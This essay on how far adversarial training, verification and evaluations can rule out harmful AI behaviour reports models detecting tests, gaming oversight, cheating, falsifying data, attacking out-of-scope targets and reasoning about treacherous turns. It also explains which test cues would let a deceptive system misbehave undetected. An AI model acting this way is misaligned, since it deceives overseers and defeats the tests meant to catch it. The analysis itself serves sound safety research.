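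### Searching over descriptions of situations

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input rather than construct one. For example, it could supply the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without finding the factors. He called such a description a pseudo-input. Training a system against pseudo-inputs is called relaxed adversarial training.

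Christiano set two conditions. It must be easy enough for the system to behave acceptably on every permitted description. If there is a permitted description on which the system behaves unacceptably, it must be easy for the adversary to find one. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", because no system could behave well on those.

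Hubinger turned this into a penalty that a model M receives during training:

L(M) = P(Adv(M)(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ∼ deploy)

Here M is the model, x is a situation drawn from deployment, Adv(M) is the description the adversary has chosen, and C(M, x) means that the model behaves unacceptably in x. The first factor is the probability that x fits the description. The second is the probability that the model behaves unacceptably in x, given that x fits. An overseer estimates both probabilities. In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, with extra resources and, at least at first, human help.

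Suppose the overseer thinks that one session in a billion will contain the factors and that the model would then misbehave 90% of the time. The penalty for that description is 9 in ten billion. If the logs are switched off in one session in 1,000 and the model would then misbehave 1% of the time, the penalty is 1 in 100,000. The second penalty is larger, so the adversary should choose the second description. Even with perfect estimates, the penalty can be lower than the model's true failure rate, because it counts only failures that fit one description. For example, a model with 1,000 unrelated rare faults would be penalised for only one of them at a time.

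The second factor is the hard part, because testers cannot run the model on an input they cannot construct. The overseer has to work out what the model would do from its internal workings, which researchers cannot yet do reliably for a large model. The overseer may also share the model's faults, since it is built from the same model. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developer already trusts, which could catch a problem before the model is able to deceive its overseer. As with training on a red team's findings, the penalty may remove only the signs that the overseer checks for.

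Researchers have tried a related method, latent adversarial training, on real models. An adversary changes the model's internal activations until the model misbehaves, and training then teaches it to behave well despite the change. The adversary might produce the state a model would be in after recognising the factors, without having to find them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness* (2024) reports that this greatly improved the removal of planted backdoors when the researchers did not know the trigger and had only a vague description of the bad response. The paper's suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* is too strong, because the developer still has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, and success on planted backdoors may not carry over to habits that develop in ordinary training.

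Other work comes close to finding descriptions of triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a public copy of one of the sleeper agents, whose trigger was a deployment marker. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious prompts, although none of them set off the behaviour. For a model whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such hints would be very useful to a red team because they narrow the search from all possible text to a theme.

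### Proving that no harmful input exists

Formal verification would cover inputs that nobody can construct, because it proves a claim about every input of some kind. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, explain how this works for neural networks that classify images. Tiny changes to an image can cause such networks to make absurd mistakes. In one example, a network classified an image as a sloth, then as a race car after each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078, both times with more than 99% confidence.

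To prove that no small change to an image can alter the network's answer, the researchers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and b anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Its output must then lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The researchers pass such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible score for "sloth" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer. The calculated ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the method may fail to find a proof even when no permitted change could alter the answer, but any proof it does find is valid.

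By 2019 these methods worked well on handwritten digits and small photographs. Kohli and colleagues said the methods did not scale easily to the networks of that time, and today's language models are far larger. No comparable proof seems to exist for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

Specifying what to prove may be a worse obstacle than size. We can state exactly that an image's label must not change when its pixels change slightly, but nobody knows how to state exactly that an agent does no harm. A developer could train a judge model and try to prove that the agent never does anything the judge would classify as harmful, but the proof would inherit every mistake the judge makes. Kohli and colleagues also say that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and they hope that systems can learn specifications from human feedback.

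Undetectable backdoors set another limit. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a malicious trainer could replace a perfectly robust classifier with one that can be fooled on every input, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. An efficient verifier therefore cannot approve the robust classifier and reject the backdoored one. As before, this assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not prevent a developer from verifying a network that it trained honestly.

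Verification is more realistic for a narrow rule, such as that the software-maintenance agent never issues the command that deletes backups. But a developer can usually enforce such a rule without a proof about the network, by giving the agent an account that cannot delete backups.

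## Systems that can tell a test from real use

Testers can create exactly the right situation to elicit harmful behaviour and still see none, because the system recognises the test. It may behave differently when the same situation arises in deployment.

### The treacherous turn and the staged opportunity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most worrying version of this in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn. In this scenario, a system has aims its developers would reject, and understands that they will retrain it or switch it off if it reveals them. It behaves well while misbehaviour would fail, and acts on its aims once it expects to succeed. Bostrom was arguing against the proposal to watch an AI in a sandbox and release it if it behaves. Friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well there, so the developer cannot tell from good behaviour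 which kind it has. A more capable system should also be better at hiding its aims, so test results could improve with every generation until the turn.

The argument assumes that the system has goals beyond its current task, knows that its developers are judging it, and sticks to its plan over thousands of sessions, often without remembering earlier ones. If any one of these assumptions is false, the system will not make a treacherous turn, though it may behave differently in tests for other reasons.

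Paul Christiano replied that testers can stage an opportunity instead of waiting for a real one. For example, they could let the software-maintenance agent find an administrator's password and a notice that all logging will be down for an hour. An agent that has been waiting for such a chance will take it and be caught inside the sandbox. This works only if the agent cannot tell staged opportunities from real ones, so that it must either take both and get caught or pass up both and do no harm. An agent that can tell them apart will pass up only the staged ones.

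The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as a problem of generalisation in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer can safely train and test a system only where a catastrophe is impossible. The system's good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where it could cause a catastrophe, and the developer can't check this directly without risking one. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

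Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. He also points out that the system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. But even a system that isn't deceiving anyone might behave differently with real power, because it has never had any. If developers could rule out deception, Carlsmith argues, they could study similar transitions where mistakes would do little harm. For instance, they might check whether an agent that behaves well with read-only access still does so when it can change files. He accepts that attempts to rule out deception could easily fail.

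### A ceiling on what a clean test can miss

Christiano's condition is all or nothing, but recognition comes in degrees. Suppose the system has to guess which situations come from tests and which from real use. Its advantage is the share of real situations that it calls real, minus the share of tests that it wrongly calls real. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect recognition gives 1. If we take the best advantage the system could achieve, then:

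(harm rate in deployment) − (harm rate in tests) ≤ advantage

To see why, imagine an observer who guesses "real" whenever the system does harm and "test" otherwise. This observer correctly guesses "real" as often as the system does harm in deployment, and wrongly guesses "real" as often as the system does harm in tests, so the observer's advantage is the difference between the two harm rates. The system could make the same guesses by noticing what it is about to do, so its own best advantage must be at least as large.

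Suppose a system can at best identify 60% of real situations and 60% of tests correctly. It wrongly calls 40% of tests real, so its advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it never does harm in tests, that result alone is consistent with a harm rate of up to 20% in deployment. More tests of the same kind would not lower this limit, because they can only confirm that the harm rate in tests is close to zero.

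The 20% is a ceiling, not a forecast. A system with no inclination to do harm will do none, however well it recognises tests.

Whether a hostile system could reach the ceiling depends on how it achieves 60% accuracy in telling tests from real use. Suppose a fifth of real sessions contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, a fifth of tests contain an unmistakable sign that they are tests, and the system guesses at random on the rest. It will be right 60% of the time. It could do harm in every session it knows is real and in no others, so it would never be caught in a test and would reach the ceiling of harm in 20% of real sessions.

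Now suppose the system can only guess whether a session is real, and its guess is right 60% of the time. If it did harm whenever it guessed that a session was real, it would do harm in 60% of real sessions and 40% of tests. However it used the guess, its harm rate in deployment could be at most 1.5 times its rate in tests, so a rate of zero in tests would mean zero in deployment. Testers should therefore worry less about a general air of artificiality than about single details that reveal for certain whether a session is a test.

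When the possible actions are catastrophic, even a tiny advantage in telling tests from real use may be too much. If one real session in 10,000 contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, the advantage from that sign is only 0.0001, far too small for any current benchmark to detect. A system that acted harmfully only when it saw the sign could still do so 100 times in a million real sessions.

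### How often models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

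These scores imply an advantage of at least 0.31 for the weakest models and 0.53 for the best. If a developer's tests are as easy to recognise as these, a clean result leaves a ceiling of at least 31%.

A developer's own tests may be harder to recognise than those in this collection. Here the real transcripts leaned towards coding sessions and the tests towards short questions, so the models could use the subject as a clue. All the models that judged transcripts also found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. On the other hand, nobody has checked whether models answer honestly when asked if a transcript is a test, and a model could hide its ability by giving wrong answers.

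*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined the internal activations of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found that the ability to recognise tests grew steadily with size. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

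Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in a test in up to a third of its runs in some environments, and Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo's newest published figures, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are for a near-final version of Astra in six test environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

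In one of those environments, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests. Because Astra recognised them so often, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

What a model says about being tested can also leave out much of what goes on inside it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator. They then used the difference in activations to score how test-like the model's internal response to any other prompt was. At each model's best layer, a test question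 scored higher than a real user's message over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions showed no sign that it recognised a test. The models were also hardly more likely to comment on testing when a prompt scored high.

The gap between how often a model recognises a test and how often it says so may be growing for the most capable models. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra may therefore recognise tests more often than it says.

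Anthropic now also checks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. A program with access to the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a choice shaped by recognition could be anything from a polite remark about the test to a decision not to cheat in it.

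### What recognition does to behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes too. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a study published in September 2025, after training OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 kinds of test, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so the researchers altered this reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it described the situation as real. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognition explained part of the fall.

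Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being in a test. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. The model may behave somewhat worse when it thinks the situation is real. Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices misuse. In that case, the model would do the same in real use, and the suppression simply damaged a useful habit. thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to test which explanation is right.

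An easier method is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the model was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Telling Fable 5.1 the same thing made almost no difference (57% and 53%).

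Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's other planted situations, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. If this holds up, this pattern should worry testers most, because the model would show almost no bad behaviour in the situations people build to catch it. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tested the effect of the line in only one environment. The line also reveals to the model that the benchmark measures behaviour, which may matter more than revealing that it is a benchmark.

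Models differ in how much they react to cues about oversight. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they would not be. The difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of these models were small or old, and nothing was at stake in the dilemmas.

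Recognising a test can also make a model look worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in roughly comparable sessions of real coding work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

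The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

These figures also show that the ceiling can be far from what happens in real use. Even if we count only stated recognition, each of the six models had an advantage of at least 0.335 (57.0% minus 23.5%), so a clean result on this test would have left a ceiling of at least 33.5%. Yet the models did better in real use than in the test.

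### Recognition without an intent to deceive

A model does nothing wrong by recognising a test. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude say it is fine to point out a suspected test, but prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real. Tests of a model that behaves this way are informative even when it recognises them.

OpenAI draws a similar distinction. It uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. A monitor classifies cases by reading the model's reasoning, which OpenAI accepts cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

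A model can game oversight without planning to misbehave later. It may have learned in training that guessing what graders want earns a higher score. It may also act carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it published its malicious package. The motive doesn't change the limit on what a test can show, but it greatly affects what a developer should expect from the model. A model that is careless in tests will look worse than it is, while one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave will look better.

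The evidence so far fits score-seeking and carelessness at least as well as it fits a treacherous turn. This is only mildly reassuring, because a system that habitually works out what its graders want has a skill that a deceptive system would need.

### Why isolation gives the test away

Confinement and realism conflict because many of the measures that confine an agent also help it recognise a test. If customers' agents have internet access and tested agents do not, an agent can tell tests from real use perfectly by trying once to open a connection. The advantage is then 1 and the ceiling is 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now uses in training, is harder to recognise, but an agent could notice that the news stops on a certain date.

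Simulated services have the same weakness. According to Infobae, OpenAI says its more capable models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. An environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next.

AISI's July incident showed that the agents would attack outsiders in a real setting, but the test put those outsiders at risk. AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour in Astra using language models to simulate every tool, so nothing could reach the outside world. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

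Nobody was at risk in these runs because the environment was simulated, but the simulation also makes the results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before they went out of scope, so Astra's belief that a target is fake doesn't guarantee that it is. AISI was still running experiments to settle this when OpenAI published the system card.

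It is hardest to make a test both realistic and safe when it involves the most dangerous actions. A tester can give an agent a real account with ten dollars in it, but not real control of a power grid. Carlsmith points out that the range of safe situations also shrinks as systems become more capable, because a system that can manipulate people or get past ordinary security has dangerous options in almost any situation.

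A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by restricting deployment too. If the software-maintenance agent uses a local copy of its packages and has no internet access at any customer's site, the missing connection in the test doesn't help it tell the test from real use. This restriction makes the agent less useful.

Staging many opportunities to misbehave, including some during real use, might also deter a system that fears getting caught. Suppose 99 of every 100 apparent opportunities are staged. If the system notices a clue that is ten times as common in real opportunities as in staged ones, the chance that this opportunity is real rises from 1% to only about 9%, so a cautious system would still hold back. But a clue that is 10,000 times as common raises the chance to 99%, and the deterrent fails.

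### Testing the remedies

Making the tasks more realistic is the obvious remedy, but also the hardest to judge from the results alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around very difficult hacking tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) objects that the situation is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI answers that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about the planted targets.

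On that evidence, Astra probably did improve, since Sol attacked despite its own suspicions. But the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Replaying real sessions gives the system fewer clues that it is being tested. In its simulated deployments, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol, using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This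 check is sensible, but it can't exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without putting it into words.

OpenAI also gave a copy of Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. This implies an advantage of at least 0.07, so even with a simulation this good, the ceiling is more than 100 times Astra's rate of serious flags, which was 0.063%. Replacing more of the old conversation may not help much. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages in real conversations, traces of the original author still affected how real the conversations looked. Replays also seldom offer the kind of opportunity that a treacherous system would be waiting for.

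The remaining remedy is to read and alter the system's internal states. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models internally represent whether a prompt comes from a test, and that a simple probe can detect this. Testers can use such probes to find the tests that look most artificial to the model, and can suppress the representation to see whether behaviour gets worse. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model usually don't have.

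Suppression is also incomplete. In Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, it reduced how often the model said it was in a test, but did much less to reduce unstated recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested suppression on a model whose recognition of tests shows up as a marker in its output. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation made the marker almost disappear, while changing the model's activations had less effect. Telling the model that it was in deployment also worked less well than that line, perhaps because a deployed model may still be under evaluation. However, a capable system may not believe what the prompt says. Even a system that no longer thinks it is being tested may not conclude that it has a chance to misbehave.

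Hsu and Arnesen's approach avoids some of these difficulties by directly measuring how behaviour differs between tests and real use. A developer who did this for every new model would learn whether its tests tend to make the model look better or worse than it is in real use. But the method only works for misbehaviour that is common enough to count and mild enough to tolerate in real use. For an action that must never happen, a developer has no rate from real use to compare with test results. The developer would have to assume that the difference found for minor misbehaviour also holds for catastrophic actions, which would be false for a system that saves its misbehaviour for the one occasion that matters.
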